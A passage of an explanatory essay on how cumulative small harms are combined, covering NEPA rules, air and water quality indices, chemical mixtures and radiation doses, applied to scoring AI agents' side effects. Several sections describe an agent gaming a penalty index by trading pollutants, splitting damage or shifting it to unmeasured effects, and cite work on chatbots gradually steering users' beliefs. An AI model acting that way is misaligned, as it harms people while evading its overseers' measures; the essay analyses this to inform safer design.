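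The Supreme Court's May 2025 decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a planned railway, also narrowed what agencies must consider. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) explains that the decision constrains the analysis of separate but related projects and gives agencies more discretion. Federal guidance now directs agencies to consider "the proposed action at hand and that action's effects," as quoted in Orrick's *CEQ Issues Final Rule Eliminating NEPA Regulations Path to NEPA Reform* (2026). Columbia Law School's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* reports that in February 2026 the Interior Department removed its requirement to analyze cumulative impacts. By August, Harvard EELP's *Agencies Narrowed NEPA Requirements* (2026) also listed the energy and agriculture departments and the Environmental Protection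 Agency.

On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (2026) describes it as the biggest overhaul in decades of the federal permitting process for energy projects. The September text of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, directs agencies to consider the "reasonably foreseeable environmental effects" of major federal actions. That phrase alone doesn't settle whether an agency has to add in the effects of other projects.

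A later Senate version of the bill added a size limit. A project with money from the Department of Transportation could be exempt from NEPA only if the federal share was below $10 million, according to the *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment* by the Democrats on the Senate energy (ENR) and environment (EPW) committees. This limit creates the same incentive as the 2,500-pig limit, unless another rule makes agencies assess connected projects together.

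European Union law takes the opposite approach. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Ireland could not exempt projects such as peat extraction and tree planting for their size alone, because many projects below the limit could together have significant effects. The EU's directive on environmental impact assessment, as amended in 2014, requires assessments to cover the combined effects of a project and other existing or approved projects.

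This works like a running total, and later developers bear most of the burden. If ten quarries open along a river one after another, the tenth has to take the other nine into account, and authorities may refuse it although it does no more damage than the first. Similarly, an AI agent under a shared budget may be refused an order late in the day because earlier actions have used up the budget.

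## What air and water quality indices show

Environmental agencies have faced the same choice of rule since the 1960s. An air quality index combines measurements of several pollutants into one number, so its designers have to decide whether three fairly high readings are worse than one very high reading. Researchers have tried several of the rules on monitoring data, and in Canada they could also compare pollution with death records.

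### From concentrations to one number

Wayne Ott's book *Environmental indices* (1978) set out a framework that covers nearly all such indices. In the first step, the designer converts the concentration of each pollutant into a sub-index on a common scale, on which 100 usually marks the legal standard. Many agencies do this by joining a few fixed points with straight lines. In the US system, for example, 155 to 254 micrograms of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometers across) per cubic meter of air corresponds to sub-indices from 101 to 150. A reading of 200 therefore gives

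101 + (200 − 155) × (150 − 101) / (254 − 155) ≈ 123

The second step combines the sub-indices, which correspond to the sizes of an agent's individual side effects. *National Air Quality Index* (Central Pollution Control Board, India, 2014) lists the candidate methods as a weighted sum, the root-sum-power rule, the root mean square, and the largest or smallest sub-index.

The first air quality index, created by Marvin Green in 1966, was the plain average of a sub-index for sulfur dioxide and one for smoke, and officials were to issue alerts when it reached 50, 60 and 68 (Shah and Patel, 2021, *A Review of Chronological Evolution of Air Quality Indexing Systems*). Suppose sulfur dioxide reached 1.5 parts per million, which Green classed as extreme, while smoke stayed at the desired level. The sub-indices would be 100 and 25 and their average 62.5, so officials would not issue the third alert.

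### Ambiguity and eclipsing

Green's index suffers from eclipsing, which means that an index can look acceptable when one of its components is bad. The opposite fault is ambiguity, which means that an index can look unacceptable when every component is acceptable. The Central Pollution Control Board illustrates both faults with two pollutants and a limit of 100. Readings of 70 and 70 add up to 140, which is over the limit even though neither pollutant is. Readings of 120 and 60 average 90, which is under the limit even though the first pollutant exceeds it.

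| Rule | Readings 70 and 70 | Readings 120 and 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 140 (ambiguous) | 180 |
| Average | 70 | 90 (eclipsed) |
| Root of the summed squares | 99 | 134 |
| Maximum | 70 | 120 |

Swamee and Tyagi (2000), in *Describing Water Quality with Aggregate Index*, define eclipsing a little more broadly, as an index's insensitivity to a single variable. Both faults vary in severity. An index of 99 is a small error if the worst reading is 101 and a dangerous one if that reading is 400. *Using penalty functions to evaluate aggregation models for environmental indices* (2010) therefore measures the faults on a continuous scale instead of recording only whether an index has them.

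The Central Pollution Control Board chose the maximum for India, partly because it has neither fault. The Board also reasoned that a health-based index could not add or weight pollutants, because nobody knew their combined health effects. But using the maximum also means assuming something about those effects, which is that the other pollutants make no difference once we know the worst one. An older index for Vancouver stated a similar assumption. If the combined effects are unknown, assuming that the other pollutants make no difference is no more cautious than assuming that the effects add up, and it is less cautious if they do.

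### The highest reading wins

The US Air Quality Index uses the maximum. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines it as "the highest index value" and requires agencies to name the pollutant responsible. Values from 51 to 100 count as moderate, and values from 101 to 150 as unhealthy for sensitive groups.

| Three sub-indices | US index | Category | Root of the summed squares |
|---|---|---|---|
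| 95, 95, 95 | 95 | Moderate | 165 |
| 101, 10, 10 | 101 | Unhealthy for sensitive groups | 102 |
| 101, 101, 101 | 101 | Unhealthy for sensitive groups | 175 |

The first day gets a better category than the second, although two of its pollutants are more than nine times as high on the scale and the third is only slightly lower. The second and third days get the same value. An agency may publish the other pollutants' values, particularly those above 100, but according to the copy of the rule that CustomsMobile checked in September 2026, it does not have to. The index also does not reflect partial progress. If a city starts at 101, 95 and 95 and cuts the second and third pollutants to 10, its index stays at 101.

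The maximum has a practical advantage for the air quality index's original purpose. When the index is above 100, the report must name the groups sensitive to the pollutant responsible, and those groups differ between ozone and carbon monoxide. Unlike a total, the maximum identifies that pollutant.

### A formula meant to avoid both faults

Swamee and Tyagi wanted an index that responds to every pollutant without raising false alarms. Their 1999 formula for air is a root-sum-power rule. Shah and Patel give its exponent as 0.4, which refers to the outer root, so the power inside is 1/0.4, or 2.5:

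I = (S₁^2.5 + S₂^2.5 + … + Sₙ^2.5)^0.4

Here Sᵢ is the sub-index of pollutant i. The formula passes both Indian tests, because readings of 70 and 70 give 92, and readings of 120 and 60 give 128. It never eclipses a bad reading, since the result is always at least as large as the largest sub-index.

It does not avoid ambiguity, however. For n equal readings of size S, the formula gives n^0.4 × S, so the index passes 100 at a lower reading as the list gets longer:

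| Number of equal readings | Reading at which the index reaches 100 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75.8 |
| 3 | 64.4 |
| 6 | 48.8 |

Three readings of 95 give an index of 147. Six pollutants at 49 each, all of which the US system would call good, give an index just above 100. Shah and Patel describe the formula in one place as free from both faults and in another as minimizing ambiguity. Given these examples, only the second can be right.

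A different exponent would not help, because no formula can avoid both eclipsing and ambiguity and still let several moderate readings together trigger an alarm. To avoid eclipsing, the index must exceed 100 whenever any sub-index does, and to avoid ambiguity, it must stay at or below 100 whenever every sub-index does. The index therefore exceeds 100 exactly when the largest sub-index does, as it would under the maximum rule. If both conditions must hold at every level, not only at 100, the index must equal the maximum.

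Ambiguity is a fault if pollutants do no harm below their limits, because an alarm at 95, 95 and 95 is then false. But if they do some harm at every level and the harms add up, the alarm may be correct, in which case taking the maximum would miss a real problem.

### Adding risks in Canada

Canada's Air Quality Health Index starts from the second assumption. It adds the estimated increases in daily deaths from ozone (O₃), nitrogen dioxide (NO₂) and fine particles up to 2.5 micrometers across (PM2.5):

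AQHI = (10/10.4) × 100 × [(e^(0.000537 × O₃) − 1) + (e^(0.000871 × NO₂) − 1) + (e^(0.000487 × PM2.5) − 1)]

Ozone and nitrogen dioxide are measured in parts per billion and fine particles in micrograms per cubic meter, all averaged over three hours. The factor 10/10.4 only sets the scale. Suppose the readings are 40 for ozone, 20 for nitrogen dioxide and 10 for fine particles. The three terms are then 0.0217, 0.0176 and 0.0049, which add up to 0.0442, an increase of about 4.4% in deaths. The index is 4.2, which rounds to 4. Values up to 3 mean low risk, 4 to 6 moderate, 7 to 10 high, and anything above 10 very high.

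The main evidence for this formula comes from mortality data. *Promoting Pollution-Free Routes in Smart Cities Using Air Quality Sensor Networks* traces the index to studies of how mortality in Canadian cities changed with pollution over time, which modelled pollutants both singly and together. These data support the weights more strongly than they support addition. Risks usually multiply in such models, but at ordinary concentrations multiplying gives almost the same result as adding. In the example, the increase is 4.5% instead of 4.4%.

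Double counting is a bigger worry. Traffic produces both nitrogen dioxide and fine particles, so models that include only one pollutant at a time may attribute some of the same deaths to each. Adding the two estimates would then overstate the total.

An additive index can also understate a problem with a single pollutant. On a day of wildfire smoke, ozone might be at 20, nitrogen dioxide at 5 and fine particles at 50. The Canadian formula gives 3.8, which rounds to 4, the bottom of the moderate range. If the particles stayed at that level all day, the air would rate as unhealthy for sensitive groups on the US index. *Overview of Hong Kong's Air Quality Health Index* (2015) compared Hong Kong's index, which also adds risks, with the US index on data from a station in Shanghai. Hong Kong's index was higher than the US one when several pollutants were high together, and lower when only one was.

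### Clean water with one bad reading

Unlike air quality indices, water quality indices usually give cleaner water a higher score, with 100 for excellent water, so the worst component has the lowest score. *A comprehensive review of water quality indices for lotic and lentic ecosystems* reports that the weighted average is the most common additive method. Some indices multiply the scores instead, and others use the minimum operator, which returns only the lowest score.

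Suppose river A scores 90 on eight water quality measures and 10 on bacteria, while river B scores 12 on all nine.

| Rule | River A | River B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 81 | 12 |
| Geometric mean | 70.5 | 12 |
| Minimum | 10 | 12 |

The average makes river A look clean, although nobody should drink from it or swim in it. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores, helps little unless a score is close to zero. The minimum reflects the bacteria but ranks river A below river B, even though river B is bad in every respect. If the authorities cleaned up eight of river B's nine problems and left the ninth at 12, the minimum would not change.

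The decision determines which of these errors matters more. A swimmer needs the minimum score, because clear water and high oxygen do not compensate for bacteria. An official deciding which river to restore first learns more from the separate scores, since river A needs one repair and river B needs nine.

The review names a third fault, rigidity, where an index cannot include a new variable when one becomes important. Swamee and Tyagi designed their water index to allow for more variables. A power sum can also include them, but each added pollutant can only raise the result, so values from before and after the change are not comparable.

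### The same air under several rules

Motesaddi, Hashempour and Nowrouz (2017), in *Characterizing of Air Pollution in Tehran*, compared the highest sub-index with the root of the summed squares, using data from 21 monitoring stations. They list daily readings for seven dates in each of four years. On one of the 2011 dates, the sub-indices were 33, 39, 68, 30, 64 and 95. The maximum, 95, is in the moderate range, but the root of the summed squares is 146, near the top of the range for air that is unhealthy for sensitive groups.

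Putting each of the 28 days into the US categories under both rules gives:

| Category by highest sub-index | Days | Category by power sum |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | Moderate |
| Moderate | 14 | Moderate (1), unhealthy for sensitive groups (12), unhealthy (1) |
| Unhealthy for sensitive groups | 11 | Unhealthy |
| Unhealthy | 2 | Very unhealthy |

The category worsened on 27 of the 28 days and stayed the same on the other. These days are examples, not a random sample, but the average for each of the seven years in the study also worsened by one category. In 2007–08, for instance, the average was 67 under the maximum and 113 under the power sum.

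Every pollutant was within its limit on 15 of the 28 days, yet the power sum exceeded 100 on 13 of those 15 days. With Swamee and Tyagi's exponent of 2.5, it would still exceed 100 on 12 of them, although only barely on one or two.

Much of this shift comes from using category boundaries designed for single pollutants. With six pollutants, the root of the summed squares can reach 245 while every reading is within its limit. The designer could move the boundary from 100 to 245 to prevent false alarms, but then a single pollutant could rise to more than twice its limit without triggering a warning.

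The two rules differ less in other cities. Shihab's *Assessment of Air Quality through Multiple Air Quality Index Models* (2023) found that in each season, the two rules gave the same dominant category for Mosul. The aggregate index was higher overall and was the only one to class the air as unhealthy, which it did in autumn.

Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Health risk assessment of air pollution in Xinjiang, Northwest China*, applied three rules to ten years of data from 13 prefectures: the maximum, the power sum, and a health index that combines a cutoff, a sum and a maximum. The health index adds the estimated risks from all pollutants above their standards, converts the total into an equivalent concentration of each of these pollutants, and reports the highest resulting sub-index. Three pollutants just below their standards add no risk to the index, but once two are above, each one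 raises the result.

Hotan, near the Taklamakan Desert, had the worst air and Altay the cleanest under both the power sum and the health index. Hotan averaged more than 233 on the power sum and more than 223 on the health index. The two indices differed more in how much improvement they showed. Between 2015–2019 and 2020–2024, Urumqi's average fell by 26% under the power sum and by 32% under the health index.

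Li and colleagues set the exponent to 2 and report that values up to 3 have only a limited effect. That may be true of averages, but the exponent can still change an individual day's category. Three readings of 95 combine to 165 with an exponent of 2 and 137 with an exponent of 3, on opposite sides of the boundary for unhealthy air.

A change of category doesn't show which rule is better. To find out, researchers would have to compare the indices with illness or deaths on the same days. No rule can make up for missing measurements. Under the maximum rule, Tehran had 65 unhealthy days in 2008 and 234 in 2011. Fine particles were responsible for 218 of the 234, but the stations had only begun measuring them in 2010.

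### Where practice stands

In January 2026, the World Health Organization's European office supported indices based on combined risks. WHO's *Air quality indexes* (2026) concludes that they have several advantages over conventional indices, which report the pollutant that most exceeds its standard, and presents Canada's index as a model. *A new roadmap towards improving air quality indexes* (2026), WHO's news release on the report, is more cautious and advises countries to develop such indices "where feasible" and adapt them to local conditions. Canada's weights may be wrong for a city with desert dust, and many countries lack the health data to estimate their own.

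The report also recommends publishing the concentration of each pollutant alongside the index. This avoids part of the dispute, because readers can then distinguish readings of 95, 95 and 95 from 95, 10 and 10. The Tehran study tried a more compact solution, pairing the power sum with a second number between 0 and 1 that shows whether one pollutant dominates or several contribute equally.

The United States still uses the highest sub-index as its overall air quality index. AirNow's *Technical Assistance Document for the Reporting of Daily Air Quality* (updated May 2026) helps local agencies report it. China's official index also takes the maximum.

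### When an agent optimizes the index

The conditions that a public index measures mostly have causes unrelated to the index. Traffic, heating and still air often raise several pollutants at once, so the maximum is usually a fair guide to the rest. It may be a worse guide when an agent runs a factory and is penalized by the same index, because the agent has a reason to let other pollutants rise. As with plan C, their readings can rise to match the worst one without increasing the penalty.

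Under Canada's formula, every increase in a pollutant counts, but the agent can offset it by cutting another pollutant. It could let fine particles rise from 10 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre if it cut nitrogen dioxide from 30 parts per billion to about 8, and the index would not change. That trade is fair if the weights are right. If the weight on particles is too low, the agent will make the trade whenever that helps it reach its goal, and deaths will rise while the index stays level. The same error in a public forecast would also be bad, because the reading would be somewhat too low on smoky days, but it would not lead anyone to create more smoke.

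Governments also use indices to control pollution, so the contrast is only partial. Under Ontario's 1970 index, a minister could order major polluters to cut back once the value passed 32. Such a rule gives polluters a reason to care how the index is calculated, much as pig farmers cared about the 2,500-animal limit.

The same arithmetic applies to AI agents. Any formula for scoring side effects that avoids both false alarms and hidden bad effects must give the same pass-or-fail results as the maximum rule. A designer who combines effects needs new limits for the combined score, since limits set for single effects will be far too strict for a sum and too lax for an average. An evaluation report can list the largest effects next to the total, as the WHO report recommends for pollutants.

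Canada's researchers could express ozone and fine particles in the same unit because both affect the number of deaths, which cities had recorded for years. No comparable records link deleted files, leaked passwords and blocked corridors to a single outcome, so an agent's designer has to choose their relative weights largely by judgment. An agent could also learn to shift its damage to things the list leaves out, whereas Tehran's index omitted fine particles only because the stations did not yet measure them.

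## When small harms add, fade or compound

Canada's air quality index adds up the risks from several pollutants because each seems to cause some deaths of its own. Some other small harms fade before the next one arrives, and others do nothing until there are enough of them to break something. A designer needs to know which of these patterns an agent's side effects follow before choosing a rule, and the arguments about torture and dust specks don't settle this factual question.

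### Three patterns

Suppose an agent overcharges a company by $1 in each of 1,000 transactions. The company loses $1,000, and the sum rule fits this case exactly because the last dollar lost harms the company as much as the first.

Now suppose an agent sends unnecessary requests to a website. Each adds d to a backlog, and the site clears a share f of the backlog before the next request arrives. Right after the n-th request, the backlog is

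d × (1 − (1 − f)ⁿ) / f

which never exceeds d/f. If d is 1 and the site clears a fifth each time, the backlog stays below 5 whether the agent sends a hundred requests or a million. A sum would make the million look ten thousand times as bad. The designer should penalize the largest backlog, or limit how often the agent sends requests.

Finally, suppose an agent leaves a one-gigabyte log file on a server after every task, and the server has 1,000 gigabytes free. The first 999 files do no harm, but the next one fills the disk and the server stops. The maximum rule counts only the largest file, so the penalty stays small however many files accumulate. A fixed penalty per file is too high for the first file and far too low for the last. A total budget well below 1,000 gigabytes works better.

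| What happens | Damage from n harms of size d | Rule it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Harms add | n × d | Sum |
| The system repairs itself between harms | At most d/f | Limit on accumulated damage |
| The system has a tipping point T | None until n × d reaches T, then a large loss | Budget below T |

Many systems repair themselves but also have a tipping point. Suppose a service clears 10% of its backlog each day and fails if the backlog passes 8. An agent that adds 0.8 a day will never make it fail, although it adds 80 in a hundred days. An agent that adds 0.9 a day will make it fail on day 21, after adding 18.9. A budget that never refills would have stopped the first agent too, so the budget should recover at the same speed as the service. Omelchenko notes that the same leaky-reservoir equation describes repeated doses of a drug and radiotherapy given over several sessions, but a designer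 would still have to measure how quickly their particular system recovers.

### Eight chemicals with no effect alone

Chemicals can have an effect together even when each is at a concentration that has no observed effect alone, so a regulator who sets a separate limit for each chemical may miss the effect of a mixture. In *Something from "nothing"*, Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002) tested eight chemicals that weakly imitate the hormone estrogen, including bisphenol A, on yeast cells engineered to respond to estrogen. They mixed the chemicals in proportion to their potency so that no single one would dominate. Each chemical was at half its no-effect concentration, which is the highest concentration at which no effect is observed. The mixture produced up to 40% of the largest possible response.

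The reason is the shape of the dose-response curve. Suppose all eight chemicals follow the curve

response = D² / (1 + D²)

where D is the dose, measured in multiples of the dose that produces half the maximum response. At D = 0.1, one chemical produces a response of 1%, which is easy to miss in an experiment. There are several ways to predict what eight such doses do together:

| Method | Calculation | Predicted response |
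|---|---|---|
| Effect summation: add the responses | 8 × 1% | 8% |
| Independent action: treat the responses as independent chances | 1 − 0.99⁸ | 8% |
| Concentration addition: add the doses, then read the curve | 0.8² / (1 + 0.8²) | 39% |

Concentration addition treats the chemicals as stronger and weaker versions of the same substance. A mixture produces a given effect when

c₁/E₁ + c₂/E₂ + … + cₙ/Eₙ = 1

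where cᵢ is the concentration of chemical i in the mixture and Eᵢ is the concentration at which it would produce that effect alone. In the yeast experiment, this method predicted the results very well, while effect summation and independent action clearly underestimated them.

The order of the steps in an aggregation rule therefore greatly affects the penalty. Squaring each of the eight doses and then adding the results gives 0.08, while adding the doses first and then squaring the total gives 0.64. Squaring each dose separately makes the mixture look harmless, even though the mixture is dangerous because harm rises faster than the total dose.

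A test on yeast cells with eight chemicals that imitate the same hormone is a favorable case for adding doses. However, Backhaus, Scholze and colleagues (2025) report in *Including a Mixture Allocation Factor in the REACH Revision* that the method works for mixtures in general, and only about 5% of mixture experiments departed from the predictions by a relevant amount. They also cite animal experiments in which phthalates and pesticides with different mechanisms together caused malformations, even though the dose of each chemical was well below its no-effect level.

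### When the sum and the maximum nearly agree

Regulators use a simple form of concentration addition. They divide each chemical's dose by its permitted dose to get a hazard quotient, then add the quotients to get the hazard index. An index above 1 warrants a closer look.

Price and Han (2011), in *Maximum Cumulative Ratio (MCR) as a Tool*, asked how much a regulator misses by checking one chemical at a time. Their maximum cumulative ratio is the hazard index divided by the largest hazard quotient. They give an example of two people exposed to five chemicals:

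| | Hazard quotients | Hazard index | Largest quotient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 | 3 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Person 2 | 2.7, 0.29, 0.008, 0.001, 0.001 | 3 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

Person 1 exceeds no separate limit, even though their total exposure is three times the level of concern. Person 2 exceeds a separate limit and also has a hazard index above the level of concern. The largest quotient leaves out 1 − 1/ratio of the hazard index, which is 73% for person 1 and 10% for person 2.

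The ratio of a plan's summed harm to its worst single harm is 1 when one item does all the harm and n when n items do equal harm, so it also measures how far apart the sum rule and the maximum rule are. It is 1 for plan B, 980 for plan C and 1,000 for plan A. When no plan open to an agent has a ratio above 1.3, a plan whose worst effect is more than 1.3 times another's also has the larger sum, because the other plan's sum is at most 1.3 times its own worst effect. The two rules can then disagree only about plans whose worst effects are within 30% of each other, and a designer doesn't need to argue over which rule to use.

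Price and Han calculated the ratio for 3,099 samples of US surface water collected between 1992 and 2001, each containing at least five detectable pesticides or breakdown products. The hazard index was above 1 in only 63 samples. The ratio averaged 1.8 overall but 1.3 in those 63, where it never exceeded 3.1. In the most toxic water, one or two chemicals caused most of the hazard. When Price and Han assumed that undetected chemicals were present just below the detection limit, the average ratio rose to 4.0 for all samples but hardly changed for the most toxic ones.

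Even at the average ratio of 1.3, separate limits can miss a bad sample. If its hazard index is 1.2, the largest quotient is 0.92, so every chemical passes. But this can happen only when a sample's hazard index is no larger than its ratio. In this data set, separate limits would have caught every sample with an index above 3.1.

Price and Han worked for Dow Chemical, which had an interest in the result, but some of their assumptions made the water look worse than it was, such as that people drank two liters of it untreated every day. The bigger limitation is that the samples were tested only for pesticides. Backhaus and colleagues estimate that unidentified chemicals may cause more than 90% of the toxic effects observed in environmental and human samples. Including them could raise the ratio, or lower it if one of them dominates. A ratio calculated from an AI agent's logs would have the same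 weakness, because it would cover only recorded side effects.

### A smaller limit for each chemical

A regulator who wants to limit the sum often doesn't know what else is in the mixture. Backhaus and colleagues propose to solve this with a mixture allocation factor in REACH, the EU's main law on industrial chemicals. Under the law, each chemical can currently have a risk quotient (exposure divided by the regulatory threshold) of up to 1. With a factor of 5, the limit would fall to 1/5, so the quotients of five chemicals could not add up to more than 1.

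The factor can be smaller than the number of chemicals, because most chemicals use up little of their share. Suppose five chemicals have quotients of 0.7, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, which add up to 1.2. A factor of 2.5 caps each at 0.4 and reduces the total to 0.9, and only one producer has to make a reduction. But no fixed factor can guarantee a safe total if the number of chemicals keeps growing. With a factor of 5, fifty chemicals with quotients of 0.19 would all pass, and their total would be 9.5. An AI agent that can split its damage could exploit such a limit more easily than an industry could, because the industry would have to develop new chemicals.

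Backhaus and colleagues recommend starting with a factor of 5, the low end of the 5 to 100 range under discussion. Cefic's *Action 6* (2025), a position paper from the European chemical industry's association, opposes the idea, arguing that the factor would burden companies without dealing effectively with combined exposure, and that the vast majority of monitored unintended mixtures are no concern for the environment. Price and Han's water samples fit that last claim fairly well, but Backhaus and colleagues cite a study of declining sperm quality in which combined exposures were 5 to 100 times the acceptable total. Both claims could be true, since they concern different chemicals and different harms.

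For now, the EU has no such factor. On April 27, 2026, Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall indicated to the European Parliament that the Commission would not reopen REACH, according to *REACH revision abandoned* (2026), a notice from the flame-retardant industry group pinfa. The European Commission's *Researchers call for greater consideration of chemical mixtures to improve EU chemical safety legislation* (2026) publicized the proposal in August but said no major changes to the law were expected soon. *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (Lorusso, 2026) explains that the Commission could still make technical amendments to the law's annexes, though it is unclear whether these would include the factor.

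### Tiny doses of radiation in many people

In the yeast experiment, all eight doses reached the same cells. In radiation protection, by contrast, many people may each receive a tiny dose, and no one person receives the total.

The linear no-threshold model assumes that cancer risk rises in a straight line from a dose of zero, so the expected number of deaths depends only on the collective dose, the sum of everyone's doses. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, reports an official US estimate that an extra 100 millirem a year raises a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%. The average American receives about 620 millirem a year from all sources. The model predicts the same 3,500 additional deaths whether a million people get an extra 100 millirem a year or 100 million people get an extra 1 millirem a year.

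Nobody could check the second prediction by counting deaths, because about 20 million of those 100 million people would die of cancer anyway, and chance alone would typically move that number by about 4,000. The true number of extra deaths is zero if such small additions do no harm.

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice many countries follow, uses the linear model to set limits. But in its 2007 recommendations it warns against predicting cancer deaths by adding up trivial doses across large populations. Its reason is that the risks at such doses are too uncertain, which is not an objection to adding itself.

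The yeast experiment can't settle the dispute, because doses in different people never combine. But an extra millirem does add to the radiation each person already receives, so if there were a threshold, the extra millirem would be harmless only to people whose total dose stayed below it.

US policy is moving towards ignoring the smallest doses. Existing rules set dose limits and also require operators to keep exposure "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). An executive order in May 2025 required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider both ALARA and the linear model. In July 2026, the NRC proposed to drop ALARA, which it considers too subjective. It kept the linear model because no alternative had enough scientific support. The limit for the public would remain at 100 millirem a year above background. Operators would not have to reduce doses below 25 millirem, and between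 25 and 100 they could weigh the costs of reducing them against the benefits.

The proposal sets a cutoff, replacing a rule under which every millirem counts. The NRC's own linear model predicts 840 additional cancer deaths among a million people who each receive an extra 24 millirem a year, yet nobody would have to reduce that exposure. The NRC can defend this on grounds of cost or uncertainty, but not by claiming that its model predicts no harm.

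Health physicist Emily Caffrey told Pappas that operators had simply driven doses as low as possible and that "the 'reasonable' part got lost." Amir Bahadori, a nuclear engineer, doubted that doses now well below 25 millirem would stay there without pressure from regulators. The Union of Concerned Scientists saw no technical or practical basis for the change, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The comment period ended on August 31 (National Law Review, 2026). In July, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reported that the Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA and that the NRC expected to finalize its rule in the coming months.

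### Small harms from AI

The evidence for AI is much thinner. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has argued that AI could cause an existential catastrophe gradually, without a single decisive event such as a takeover. Lesser harms, such as manipulation and economic disruption, would weaken society until a shock that it could once have survived brought it down. This tipping-point argument rests on scenarios. Nobody has measured how close society is to such a point or how quickly it recovers.

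In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) apply a similar idea to chatbots. They imagine a user who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and makes it harder for the user to consider different ones. A safety test that scores one answer at a time would not detect this.

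Li, Jiang and Liu's data come from social media. In one study, people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage became more likely to express it again. In another, social media use was associated with better moods in some adolescents, worse moods in others, and little or no difference in the rest, so an average would have hidden those who felt worse. Li, Jiang and Liu say the comparison with social media suggests what to investigate but doesn't prove that repeated use of AI is harmful. They also cite research in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness.

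They point out that details a user shares for separate tasks can reveal more in combination. Even the sum rule is too lenient in this case. Suppose a user lives in a city of a million people. The user's year of birth narrows the candidates to about 12,500, the neighborhood to 125, and an unusual occupation to probably one. If a designer rates each disclosure by what it reveals alone, all three look minor, and so does their total. The penalty for each disclosure has to depend on what the agent has already disclosed.

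Harm can also grow because one actor's behavior affects another's. Harris and Topaz (2026), in *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades*, model human institutions whose members do harm only under enough pressure. They begin with a classic example of ten people, each of whom joins in once a certain number of others have:

| Thresholds | Average | People who end up joining |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
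| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 4.5 | 5 |

In the first group, each person who joins brings in the next. In the second, five people join at once and the others never do, because they won't join until nine others have. Raising one person's threshold from 1 to 2 would stop the first group's cascade after a single person had joined. Neither the average threshold nor the size of the first harm predicts the outcome.

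In the main model of Harris and Topaz, some members influence others more strongly, and rules and hierarchy put pressure on everyone. A member's net threshold is the additional pressure from colleagues needed to push that member into doing harm. The institution can withstand any shock that starts with up to k members if, for each member, the k strongest influences from others add up to less than the net threshold. For example, if a member has a net threshold of 5 and four colleagues exert influences of 3, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, the member can resist any two of them, whose combined pressure is at most 4.5, but three can exert 5.5, which is enough. One of the curved penalties also uses the sum of the k largest values, but here the sum measures pressure on a person rather than damage.

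The model also implies that members who respond strongly to one another coordinate better but spread harm more easily. The same might be true of AI agents that copy or instruct each other, unlike the simulated purchasing agents, which all reacted to one price spike rather than to each other. Harris and Topaz prove their results mathematically and have no data on AI. They also assume that a member who starts doing harm never stops. If agents can recover or an operator can correct them, the condition still prevents a cascade, but it may be stricter than necessary.
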